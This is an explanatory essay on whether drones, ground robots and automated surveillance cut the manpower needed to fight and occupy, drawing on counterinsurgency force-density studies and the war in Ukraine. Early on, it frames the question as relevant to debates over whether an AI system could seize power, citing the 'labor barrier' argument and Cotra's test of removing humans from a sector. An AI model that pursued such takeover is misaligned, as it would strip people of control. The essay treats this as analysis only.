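# Do drones, autonomy and automated surveillance reduce the manpower needed to fight and occupy?

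## What would it mean for a machine to replace a soldier?

Military automation is the use of machines for work that soldiers, guards and police would otherwise do. In 2026 it includes small drones that scout and strike, wheeled and tracked robots that carry supplies, remote-controlled guns, cameras with software that picks out faces or movement, and police databases that flag people for questioning. Most of these machines need people to operate, load and repair them and to decide how to respond to what they detect. An army may therefore take its soldiers out of a trench or guard tower and still need as many people as before.

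Armies that cannot fill their ranks have an interest in whether machines can replace soldiers. Jim Perkins, a US Army reservist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, noted that the American services were struggling to meet their recruiting goals. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects automation to let militaries do more with fewer personnel. Governments ask because troop numbers limit what they can attempt, and machines that did part of the work might let them occupy a country that is too populous to occupy today. The question also matters to people who debate whether an AI system could seize power, because one argument against that danger, the labor barrier, is that keeping humanity under control would take more human work than an AI could command or replace.

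Machines do some parts of a soldier's job well and others hardly at all, so it helps to divide the job into tasks. Eight tasks cover most of what armies and occupiers do. They *find* the enemy and *strike* him. They *hold* ground, which means that for as long as they need an area, they detect and expel or capture anyone who enters it. (Denying ground only makes an area too dangerous for the enemy to stay in, as drones and artillery do in the kill zone along a modern front.) They *guard* fixed places such as depots and borders. They *police* a population through patrols, questioning and arrests, and they *administer* it, which includes running courts, issuing permits, supplying water, paying wages and keeping officials at work. They *supply and repair* everything that the other tasks use up. They also *adapt*, changing equipment and tactics once the enemy has learned to counter the old ones.

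Fighting and occupying can require very different numbers of people. Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003) reports that 300 US special forces, with modern aircraft, guided bombs and the fighters of the Northern Alliance, brought down Afghanistan's Taliban government, and that 15,000 American and allied soldiers, 50 times as many, then stayed to secure the country. But the figure of 300 overstates how much technology reduced the manpower needed to fight, because it excludes the aircrews, everyone who kept them flying, and the Northern Alliance, a local army that did much of the fighting on the ground.

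### Substitution and displacement

Substitution happens when a machine does a task and the total number of people needed falls, counting those who operate, supply, repair and supervise the machine. Displacement happens when a machine takes a person out of danger but achieving the same result still requires people elsewhere or in other jobs.

Suppose an army guards an ammunition depot with 60 soldiers (an invented number). It replaces the sentries with cameras and remote-controlled guns, and a year later adds software that filters out false alarms.

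| Job | Sentries | Cameras and remote guns | Cameras, guns and filtering software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing watch on the perimeter | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaction force at the depot | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Operators in a bunker 20 km away | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Technicians | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| Cooks, drivers, commanders | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| **Total** | **60** | **60** | **40** |

The cameras and guns remove sentries from the perimeter but don't reduce the number of people needed to guard the depot, which is displacement. The software cuts that number from 60 to 40, which is substitution if only the people at the depot are counted. If 25 contractors in another city work only on maintaining that software, the total is 65. The army then needs fewer soldiers, but guarding the depot takes five more people than it did with sentries on the perimeter.

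When motor vehicles replaced horses, Perkins writes, the services stopped breeding, training and caring for horses and took on drivers, welders and mechanics. He expects automation to change military jobs in the same way, and he recommends that the services automate paperwork, food service and transport, then retrain the soldiers they free as drone operators, software developers, fitness coaches and therapists. An army that followed his advice could automate a great deal without becoming any smaller.

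Scharre supposes that 10,000 drones are flying at the front, which takes 10,000 pilots at one pilot each. If software let one person launch a swarm of 100, the same drones would need only 100 people. That would cut the number of operators a hundredfold, but not the number of people needed to build the drones, bring them forward and maintain them. Scharre also expects some people to remain close to the fighting, because short-range radio links to robots are easier to protect than long ones.

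A saving in manpower can also disappear because both sides make it. In a letter that HistoryNet dates to 1877, Richard Gatling, the American inventor of the first practical machine gun, described watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and the wounded, sick and dead return, most of the dead killed by disease. He thought a gun that let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for large armies. Each gun did save manpower. In *The Gun of the Age*, an 1872 article, Rogers explained that two men could work a Gatling, one to lay, load and fire it and one to stand by with a full drum. A drum held 400 rounds, which they could fire within a minute.

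Small forces with rapid-fire guns sometimes did the work of large ones when their opponents had no similar weapons. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* reports that 370 men with a few Gatlings captured Alexandria during the British invasion of Egypt in 1882 and held back thousands of rioters and Egyptian troops for four days. Wars between industrial powers still required large armies. By the First World War, all the belligerents had machine guns built on Hiram Maxim's automatic principle. Generals sent millions of men against them in frontal attacks, the armies dug in, and each side looked for a way out in gas, tanks and bombing aircraft, all of which needed their own crews and workshops. Scharre tells the story as a warning to anyone who expects drones to remove soldiers from the battlefield.

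This example is a warning rather than a law, since conscription and railways would have enlarged the armies of 1914 whatever guns they carried. But the mechanism applies generally. The number of soldiers an army needs depends on the force its enemy can bring, so when both sides have a gun that lets one man do the work of a hundred, neither can safely send the other ninety-nine home.

### Taking the humans away

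Head counts measure how much labor a machine saves. The debate about AI takeover depends instead on what the machine could do with no people there at all. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test for this in her blog Planned Obsolescence. The test asks what output would remain if every human were removed from a sector of the economy.

So far, she writes, the answer in every major sector has been none. Her example is farming. Without tractors, seed drills and harvesters, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. Without farmers, they would fall by 100 percent, because the tractors would sit idle. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines are complements, each making the other more productive.

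Cotra names three thresholds that a sector could cross as its machines improve. To state them exactly, let *Y(H, M)* be the output of humans and machines together, *Y(0, M)* the output of the machines alone and *Y(H, 0)* the output of the humans alone.

- **Adequacy:** *Y(0, M)* > 0. The machines produce something by themselves, however slowly and badly.
- **Parity:** *Y(0, M)* > *Y(H, 0)*. Losing the machines would now hurt output more than losing the humans. People may still be better at many of the subtasks.
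- **Supremacy:** *Y(0, M)* > *Y(H, M)*. Output would rise if the humans left. Chess is already like this, since a computer gains nothing from a human partner and the partner costs money.

If a mechanized farm produces 100, then *Y(H, 0)* is below 10 and *Y(0, M)* is 0. Machines have therefore replaced an immense amount of farm labor without reaching even adequacy. The same is true of the hypothetical depot. Its software reduced the staff it needs by 20, but if the remaining 40 people left, the cameras would record only until the power failed and the guns would not fire without an operator.

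People disagree about how close any sector is to adequacy. Cotra would not be "totally shocked" to learn that AI research had already passed the threshold, and she expects it to do so within a couple of years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagree about the larger question of when, if ever, AI systems could sustain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never come.

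Cotra writes about economic sectors and mentions militaries only at the end of her essay, where she imagines every country relying on a fully automated one. Applying her test to an army, task by task, extends her idea. An army has no equivalent of yield per acre, so each task needs its own measure, such as the share of intruders a guard stops or the tons a supply line delivers. The answer also depends on how long the humans stay away. Scharre points out that navies have had air defenses with an automatic mode for decades. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down without further orders. A ship with such a system passes the test for that one task over ten minutes but fails over a month, because nobody reloads the launchers. Unlike a tractor, an unattended weapon would also face an enemy studying it for weaknesses from the first day.

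Nobody is likely to test whether machines can replace soldiers by removing all the soldiers. Cotra observes that it will be hard to notice when machines first become able to do a company's research without people, since no company hands its research to machines that can barely do it. A commander has even less reason to pull everyone out of a trench to see whether robots can hold it. The evidence therefore has to come from places where only a few people remain, and from looking closely at what they do.

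### How many people it takes to hold a population

Long before cheap drones, planners measured manpower by force density, which is the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants or, along a front, the number of soldiers per kilometer. The most influential collection of figures per inhabitant comes from Quinlivan (1995), an analyst at RAND, a research organization that works for the US military. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan argued that the number of troops needed to restore order in a country depends on the size of the population and has very little to do with the number of guerrillas. Most of the force protects people where they live and cuts guerrillas off from their support, rather than hunting them, and that work grows with the population.

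His cases run from ordinary policing to long counterinsurgencies. The last column applies each density to a country of 25 million.

| Case | Personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Same density, 25 million people |
|---|---|---|
| US police, sworn officers, early 1990s | 2.3 | 57,500 |
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 55,000 |
| UN mission in Cambodia | 2.2 | 55,000 |
| Indian forces in Punjab | 5.7 | 142,500 |
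| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 165,000 |
| British-led forces in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 500,000 |
| British forces and police in Northern Ireland | about 20 | 500,000 |

The same force density can achieve different things. In Germany, which had surrendered, 2.2 personnel per 1,000 inhabitants were enough to keep public order and control the black market. In Cambodia the UN had as many personnel per inhabitant, but it had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible means of coercing the armed factions. Brutality does not make large numbers unnecessary either. Human rights groups accused the Indian forces in Punjab of disappearances and summary executions, and the campaign still took about 115,000 personnel. Quinlivan called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and he regarded sufficient forces as necessary for success but not a guarantee of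 it.

The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual of 2006 gave a minimum of 20 personnel per 1,000 residents, which became a widespread rule of thumb. For a population of 25 million, the rule gives 500,000 personnel, including local soldiers and police. An occupier that supplied all 500,000 itself would need a larger force because foreign troops rotate. If they spent six months abroad and twelve at home, only a third would be in the country at any time, so the occupier would need 1.5 million.

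The rule has weaker support than its fame suggests. McGrath's *Troop Density* reexamines seven earlier operations, and according to its foreword, the figure of 20 rests on "some questionable assumptions".

In *Force Sizing For Stability Operations*, Kneece reports a more favorable result from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. Its team fitted a curve to 41 campaigns and estimated a 50 percent chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and a 75 percent chance at 40. Kneece takes this as confirmation that 20 per 1,000 is a minimum, but a logistic curve through those two points gives a force of that size only about a 55 percent chance. He attributes the difference from other research organizations' findings partly to how they counted inhabitants. Most of them used the population of the whole country, while his team used only that of the area where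 the troops operated. His team also defined success generously, counting every campaign in which the counterinsurgents avoided military defeat, including indecisive ones, whereas other researchers also considered the political outcome. The definition makes a large difference in a case like Algeria, where, according to an article published by the U.S. Army, the French won militarily and then conceded independence.

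There is less disagreement about the direction of the effect. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, reviewed the recent studies and found general agreement that more manpower goes with better outcomes. So 500,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude for a hostile country of 25 million, with a wide margin either way. That figure reflects work that people did with little help from drones or camera networks. A drone that kills guerrillas faster would barely reduce it, because the requirement was never based on the number of guerrillas. To lower it, machines would have to take over the watching, patrolling and checking of ordinary people, or let each soldier and police officer cover many more of them.

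## Can drones hold ground, or only deny it?

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far on how few soldiers can keep an enemy army out. Both sides use drones to watch a front of about 750 miles and attack most of what moves near it, and on some stretches Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile. From May to November 2026 the front barely moved. But small groups of soldiers on foot took most of the ground that did change hands, and where such groups got past the drones, other soldiers usually had to go in and remove them.

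### How a kill zone works

In US Army doctrine, a kill zone is the place where an ambush concentrates its fire. Ukrainians use the term for a larger area, which *The Kill Zone of Modern Warfare* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) describes as a belt of raised risk where soldiers of both armies stay for months, exposed to drones but not always hit. Shumlianskyi attributes the danger more to reconnaissance and coordination than to the drones' firepower, and says artillery with enough shells and good information could do much of the striking. People take part in all of the roughly five steps of an attack.

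1. Crews search the ground with reconnaissance drones, using thermal cameras at night. Infantry in hidden posts report what they see and hear. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) quotes Rob Lee, a former US Marine who follows the war for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia. He says the forward infantry now act more as spotters for drone operators than as a barrier to Russian soldiers.
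2. Soldiers enter the sighting on a digital map that other crews and the command post can see. Russian units have such maps too, and some of them also display Ukrainian drones that Russian radar has picked up.
3. Commanders decide which targets are worth a drone. They settle much of this in advance, by giving each crew a sector and a list of priorities. In mid-2025 they also had to ration radio channels, because most strike drones used analog links and crews had to wait their turn.
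4. A pilot flies an FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, cheap craft with a camera in its nose, into the target. Against strong cover ten of these may achieve nothing, says a drone officer in Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*, because each carries only 1.5 to 5 kilograms of explosive. A heavy bomber drone carries tens of kilograms, and artillery crews still fire as well.
5. Crews check the result on video. Ukrainian units also submit the video to a government program that verifies strikes. If the enemy was in a cellar, infantry may have to go in and look for survivors.

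The fourth step limits the speed of the whole process. Shumlianskyi reports that an operator can fly one strike drone at a time and launch one every 10 to 15 minutes, and that 20 to 40 percent hit. That is 0.8 to 2.4 hits an hour per operator, so a defender needs either many operators or attackers who arrive slowly. In Russia's Kursk region, massed North Korean infantry overwhelmed the drone operators and broke through the Ukrainian positions. Shumlianskyi writes that the Ukrainian military believed artillery with enough cluster munitions could repel 60 to 70 percent of such assaults.

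### From 3 kilometers to 25

Reports of the kill zone's depth measure at least two different things. Some measure the strip that neither army controls, often called the gray zone. *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) does this for the area near Pokrovsk, where Maurin fought in a volunteer platoon. Others measure how far from the front drones make movement dangerous, which is a much larger distance. The Washington Times (2026) uses this measure, as does *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*, a Euromaidan Press interview with Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, whose corps defends the area north of Pokrovsk.

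| Date | Depth in km | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 0.5–2 | Gray zone | Shumlianskyi |
| January 2025 | 1–2 | Gray zone near Pokrovsk | Maurin |
| June 2025 | 5–7 | Gray zone | Shumlianskyi |
| 2023–24 | 3–5 | Area saturated with drones | Euromaidan Press |
| Before May 2026 | about 20 | Area where vehicles cannot operate effectively | The Washington Times |
| July 2026 | 20–25 on each side | Area where neither army can move freely | Euromaidan Press |
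| October 2026 | 16–32 on each side | Belt of drones, mines and artillery | NPR |

Lasiichuk expected a kill zone of 30 kilometers by the end of 2026. DonPress' *Военный аналитик назвал особенности украинской килл-зоны на фронте* (2026) cites, at second hand, the French analyst Clément Molin, who in late November described a Ukrainian kill zone reaching up to 30 kilometers into Russian positions, with longer-range drones striking beyond it. The forecast looks about right, at least for what Ukraine can reach. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, gives 20 to 50 kilometers. The danger probably varies over such distances. The drone officer who remembers a zone of 3 to 5 kilometers uses the words "a lottery" only for the approach within 5 kilometers of the line.

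A deeper zone makes each forward soldier harder to relieve. A spokesman for a Ukrainian brigade told NPR that one group took four hours to walk a kilometer because they had to hide whenever they heard a drone. The chief doctor of a Kharkiv hospital said medical evacuations take more than three days on average, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Robots and heavy drones now deliver some supplies and evacuate some of the wounded.

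### How many of the casualties drones cause

Most estimates of drones' share of casualties in the war in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 lie between 70 and 80 percent. The French Institute of International Relations, cited by Reuters, estimated that the share rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to as much as 80 percent in 2025. Lee and other analysts also give 80 percent. In mid-2025 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reported the Ukrainian military's figure of about 70 percent of casualties on both sides.

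Other figures sound similar but measure different things. Lasiichuk attributes 70 to 80 percent of the "damage" in his sector to drones. Andriy Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, the state body that promotes Ukrainian defense technology, told The Washington Times that drones carry out over 80 percent of *strikes*. Many of those strikes must miss, or hit equipment rather than people.

These numbers probably overstate the share of casualties caused by drones. Much of the information comes from Ukrainian units, and drones, unlike mines, film their own attacks. In Shandryholove, a village that Ukraine retook in 2026, a battalion commander attributed 80 percent of his side's casualties to anti-personnel mines, according to Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (2026). However, drones also lay mines, so some casualties attributed to mines are partly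 due to drones. It is fairly safe to conclude that drones cause well over half of all casualties. But an army can kill most of the people who enter an area and still lose it to the rest, so casualty figures don't show whether drones can hold ground.

### Why the line is so thin

Lee told NPR that Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile in many places, in positions of two to four people hundreds of yards apart. Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* reports a similar figure from Lee and his colleague Michael Kofman, as few as six infantry per kilometer in some sectors. It says a battalion of several hundred would normally hold that kilometer. The Hoover Institution, which counts by area, gives higher numbers, with fewer than 200 soldiers typically holding a square kilometer of the active front and 10 to 30 active infantry on the line at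 any moment.

One battalion per kilometer is a demanding standard. The whole front would need 1,200 battalions, about nine for each of Ukraine's roughly 130 ground combat brigades and far more than a brigade contains. Even so, six or thirty soldiers are very few, and there are two explanations for this.

Drones have made it very dangerous for soldiers to group together. Maurin describes two Ukrainian positions near the village of Kotlyne, west of Pokrovsk, in January 2025. One was an open trench 80 meters long that the Russians already knew about. The first eight soldiers to enter it were out of combat within a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred meters away, six men in two camouflaged holes held out against the same assault for ten days, while a drone brought them water and ammunition. Maurin warns against building a doctrine on one fight. But Russia has more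 soldiers to lose, and its assault groups have shrunk too, so Ukraine's recruiting problems can't be the only reason for dispersal.

The other explanation is that Ukraine doesn't have enough infantry. Trench Art puts the shortage at around 100,000 trained soldiers, and the Conflict Intelligence Team, an open-source research group, calls it a key reason the line is so empty. Shumlianskyi describes drone defense as a workaround for the shortage. "There aren't enough soldiers to man their defensive positions, so they use drones," the military analyst Konrad Muzyka told CEPA.

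A rough calculation helps separate the effect of Ukraine's infantry shortage from that of drones. Another 100,000 infantry, spread over 1,200 kilometers, would add 83 per kilometer. If a third of them were in position at any time while the others rested and trained, a sector with six soldiers per kilometer would have about 34. That would fill many of the gaps between positions, though it is still far below several hundred. The shortage therefore explains why some sectors have six soldiers per kilometer instead of a few dozen, while drones, mines and artillery together explain why a few dozen might be enough.

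### Where denial fails

Lasiichuk says an infantry fighting vehicle could once bring 20 or 30 Russian soldiers up to the Ukrainian positions. Now they come on foot in twos and threes, along riverbeds and tree lines, preferably in weather that keeps drones from flying. Euromaidan Press reported in May 2026 that 60 to 70 percent of these infiltrators die before they reach the Ukrainian lines. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in the Kyiv Independent's *No tanks, lone soldiers* that those who get through hide and wait for others, then plan a more organized assault once enough have gathered.

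Ukrainian infantry often let Russian infiltrators walk past. Trench Art reports that commanders order small posts to pass sightings to drone crews rather than open fire, because shooting would reveal the posts' positions. The drone crews have to hunt infiltrators up to three miles behind the line on top of their usual work. If the Russians capture one or two positions, Muzyka says, gaps open immediately, and Ukraine lacks the people to close them quickly.

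Drones slowed Russian infiltrators on the outskirts of Dobropillia, a town north of Pokrovsk, but did not expel them. In *Антитепловізійні плащі й тумани*, Моримух reports a Ukrainian battalion commander's account of Russian soldiers who cross open fields alone or in pairs under cloaks that hide their body heat. The cloak warms up as the wearer walks, so he has to stop and hide until it cools, and the journey can take a week. The commander estimated that dozens had slipped between the Ukrainian positions, with fewer than a dozen in the town itself. Ukrainian search groups were going out to find them.

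Cellars are even harder for drones. The Ukrainians needed more than a month to take Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square kilometers with about 50 houses, most of them in ruins. Their drones struck Russian positions ahead of the infantry, but a company commander said it was hard to tell from the footage whether there was a basement under the rubble.

Drone crews are a weak point because they need food, batteries and relief. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) traces Ukraine's success north of the town of Lyman, in the offensive Operation Vivaldi, to months of cutting supplies to the Russian drone and electronic warfare crews. Small assault groups then infiltrated the weakened defense and advanced 10 to 15 kilometers.

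### Pokrovsk

Nearly all of these failures occurred together in the battle for Pokrovsk, a city in Donetsk Oblast. When Maurin's platoon arrived in January 2025, Russian troops were already fighting a few kilometers west of the city. They took it only about a year later, so the defense delayed them considerably.

According to Trench Art, small groups of Russians rode or walked through gaps between the overextended Ukrainian infantry and went underground, both in the city's southern neighborhoods and north of it. Meanwhile, Russian drones attacked the defenders' supplies. On December 5, 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the front daily, assessed that Russia was using drones to try to cut off all supplies to the Pokrovsk area (ISW, 2025). ISW reported that Ukrainian soldiers were still holding positions inside the city a day later.

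Axe (2026) writes in *The Russians Attacked Under Fog* that thick fog that winter finally let Russia move significant mechanized forces into Pokrovsk. Euromaidan Press dates the city's capture to about five months before its July 2026 interview with Lasiichuk, which would be around February.

Ukrainian drones could not remove Russian soldiers who had reached shelter inside Pokrovsk, and they were least effective on the days when vehicles could bring in more troops. Russian drones made the city very hard to supply, but Russia still had to send in infantry and armor to take it.

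Defenders can partly overcome the problems that fog causes for drones. When fog returned on November 13, 2026, Russian forces attacked toward the settlement of Hruz'ke, and Axe reports that the Ukrainians had suitable drones ready. By December 1, Russia had still not cut the road from Dobropillia to Kramatorsk, the next large city to the north.

### Two drone lines

Russia and Ukraine each have an initiative called the Drone Line, but with different purposes. Ukraine's began as five drone regiments and brigades that reinforce the brigades holding the front, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). They were meant to push the kill zone from 10 to 15 kilometers beyond the first Russian troops. One of the project's developers described it as a buffer behind weak units, with drone crews supporting those units and eventually training them. He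 expected the crews to concentrate on the most difficult sectors because there were too few to cover the whole front.

The Russian version organizes drone crews for an offensive. In the summer of 2025, Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army divided the ground beyond its 32-kilometer front into two belts. It assigned 165 people to clear everything that moved from the first 5 kilometers behind the Ukrainian line, and 293 people with 560 drones a day to attack supply routes in the next 5. An elite drone organization called Rubicon struck targets farther back. The larger Center Group of Forces, which was fighting for Pokrovsk, then adopted the system. By the fall, the group had about 1,700 drone crews, the densest Russian coverage on the front, but it still did not achieve a breakthrough.

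The 458 people in the first two belts amount to about 14 per kilometer of front, more than twice the six infantrymen that Lee and Kofman found on Ukraine's thinnest sectors. The armies differ, and one was attacking, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. But it suggests that drone operators have taken the place of some of the soldiers missing from the trenches, which is a displacement of manpower. Both drone lines also support infantry who hold or take the ground.

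### Who gained ground in 2025 and 2026

CEPA wrote in mid-2025 that drones had become a substitute for infantry "altogether" in some areas. Shumlianskyi disagrees, arguing that a position without a soldier in it will eventually fall, no matter how many drones are overhead. The record of territory held and lost partly supports both views.

Russia's advances in 2025 count against the view that drones can hold ground. Drones were causing most of the casualties by then, but the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) concluded on December 31 that Russia had still advanced faster than in 2024. According to ISW, Russia had gained 0.77 percent of Ukraine's territory that year by December 9, or roughly 4,650 square kilometers (410 a month).

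In 2026 a very thin line of Ukrainian infantry with a deep belt of drones almost stopped the larger Russian army's advance. AFP's *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* calculates from ISW's data that Russia took an average of about 10.5 square kilometers a month from May onward. In October Russia lost 27 square kilometers more than it gained, its second monthly net loss in a row, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). It is hard to say how much of this was due to drones, because Russia was also losing more soldiers than it recruited and Ukraine was counterattacking.

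Net figures understate how much ground changed hands. According to ISW's count, reported in Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), Russian forces seized or consolidated 196.5 square kilometers in November, for a net gain of only 19.9. About 36 percent of what they seized was ground they had infiltrated earlier. Ukrainian forces liberated or cleared 214 square kilometers that month, including areas where Russian soldiers had been present without controlling them.

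Ukraine's larger gains also needed infantry. Operation Vivaldi had retaken 277 square kilometers by October 14, with soldiers moving in twos and threes behind drone strikes. Counterattacks and clearing operations in northern Kharkiv Oblast recovered more than 204 square kilometers. Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026) reports President Zelensky's claim of another 875 around Oleksandrivka since January, though that figure comes from one side in the war.

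Infantry achieved much less without control of the air above it. Ukraine's General Staff claims that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November. ISW divides this by Russia's net gain and gets 3,424 for each square kilometer. Dividing by all the ground Russia seized gives about 347, which is a fairer measure of the losses from taking ground as opposed to keeping it. Even if the General Staff's figure is double the true one, Russia lost many soldiers for very little gain. Numbers help most when the soldiers are also well equipped. In November 2025, ISW found Ukrainian forces particularly effective when they had both enough soldiers and good equipment.

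Gaps in the line come close to Cotra's test of taking the humans away. Shumlianskyi reports that resistance crumbles once attackers get through the zone or suppress the drone operators. The attackers then either walk into empty fortifications or force the drone crews into a close-range firefight, and this had already happened by June 2025.

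## Can ground robots take over the infantry's work?

Aerial drones can't lift much, and bad weather often grounds them. *'Robots don't bleed'*, a 2026 CNN article by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, reports that ground robots carry heavier loads, run longer on a battery and work in all weather. Ukraine uses them mainly to supply its infantry and sometimes to fight in its place. They probably already save some manpower in supply. The evidence that they can replace soldiers who take and hold positions comes from a few well-publicized episodes, and almost all published accounts of them come from the units that took part.

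### How a ground robot works

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) runs on wheels or tracks and carries cargo, a wounded soldier, explosives or a remote-controlled weapon. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes operators in a command center using handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a tree line they could see only on a screen. A UGV's camera sits low, so crews use a reconnaissance drone to see the terrain from above, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026). Moving one robot can therefore take two people, in addition to those who load and repair it.

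Batteries limit how far the robots can go. The Varkhan, a cargo model that Ukraine approved in September 2026, can carry 300 kilograms for 37 kilometers or travel 50 kilometers empty, according to the maker's figures in Mint (2026). On those figures, carrying a full load 20 kilometers through the kill zone and returning empty would use 94 percent of the battery. If the trip were 25 kilometers each way, the battery would run out on the way back.

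Jamming can cut the working range of a ground robot's radio link to between 3 and 8 kilometers, according to Army Recognition's *Ukraine captures Russian position using only drones in first-ever combat operation* (2026). Mud, forest and rubble also slow the vehicles down. Software may help when the connection drops. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) relays a Ukrainian regiment's claim that a robot drove nearly 20 kilometers without anyone steering. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model. The regiment sees the software as a way to let operators concentrate on mines and ambushes.

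Many robots don't last long. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a commander says the unit's robots near Kupiansk used to complete 12 to 15 missions each but now survive three or four because of FPV drones and mines.

### From 7,500 missions a month to 31,000

Ukraine's Defense Ministry counts the robots' logistics and evacuation missions in Delta, the army's digital map system. The table shows the ministry's monthly totals for 2026, as reported in 24tv's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК*, and the daily averages calculated from them.

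| Month | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

The ministry's first figure for August was slightly higher, at 25,143, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The growth began before January. KATC (2026) reports fewer than 3,000 missions a month in the fall of 2025, so the monthly count rose more than tenfold in about a year. October's total still averages less than one mission a day per kilometer of front.

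Part of the increase may reflect better record-keeping. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) explains that units earn points for every successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment. That gives them a reason to log everything, and perhaps to split a large delivery into two missions. But tonnage has grown as well. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later.

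### Whose trips the robots replace

According to Bidochko, trucks take supplies to distribution points in the rear. Pickups, then all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, take them farther, and soldiers carry them the last stretch on foot. Robots take over where it is too dangerous to send ordinary vehicles. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries.

Ground robots also evacuate the wounded, but with less consistent results. The 3rd Assault Brigade told an interviewer that robots now conduct all its battlefield evacuations, but UA.News puts their share of all medical evacuations nationwide at no more than 0.3 percent. The national figure may include journeys farther from the front, where ambulances can drive. The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report that one battalion's robots failed to reach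 the wounded in four out of five attempts. Successful evacuations can also be slow. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from 12 kilometers away, and someone had to control or monitor it the whole time.

Supply robots save labor compared with carrying supplies on foot, but they may need more of it than pickup trucks did before drones made the roads so dangerous. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads robotic systems for the Da Vinci Wolves, a Ukrainian regiment, says a robot can carry more than roughly ten servicemen can. If a delivery occupies an operator, a drone pilot, two soldiers who load and unload, and a mechanic, then five people replace ten. When the roads were safer, two soldiers in a pickup could have delivered the same load.

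Some of that labor is in new units and workshops. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion of ground robots. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) notes a sustained need for trained operators. Factories also have to replace lost robots. If every robot lasted only three or four missions, October's work would have used up roughly 8,000 to 10,000 of them. The ministry contracted for more than 22,000 robots in about the first half of the year, or some 3,700 a month. Either robots last much longer in most places than near Kupiansk, or the fleet can't keep growing at this pace without far more production.

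### Machines are easier to replace than soldiers

Ground robots can be worth using even if they save no labor, because an army can buy another robot, while a dead soldier is a loss in himself and leaves a gap that Ukraine struggles to fill. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that frontline units often have only 50 to 60 percent of the people they should have. Bidochko gives the example of a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him did not return, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometer mission. She considers his rescue worth the loss of six robots, because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly through the same ground.

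It is a convincing argument for displacement. It also implies a slower saving in manpower, since an army that loses fewer soldiers needs fewer recruits to stay the same size. That saving is hard to measure from mission counts. President Zelensky said robots had saved lives "more than 22,000 times" in three months, but he was counting the missions they had carried out. Most of those missions would not have killed anyone if soldiers had made them, and some would not have taken place without a robot.

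### The robot that held a position for 45 days

In December 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced on Telegram that a single robot had defended a position for 45 days. UNN's *A ground drone of the Third Army Corps held a position* identifies it as a DevDroid TW 12.7, armed with a machine gun. Soldiers controlled it from shelters and used it to fire at Russians who tried to break through. The corps reported that it had lost no soldiers and that no Russian had entered the position. Kirichenko's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) quotes Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps' robot unit NC13: "Only the UGV system was present at the position." Kirichenko adds that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

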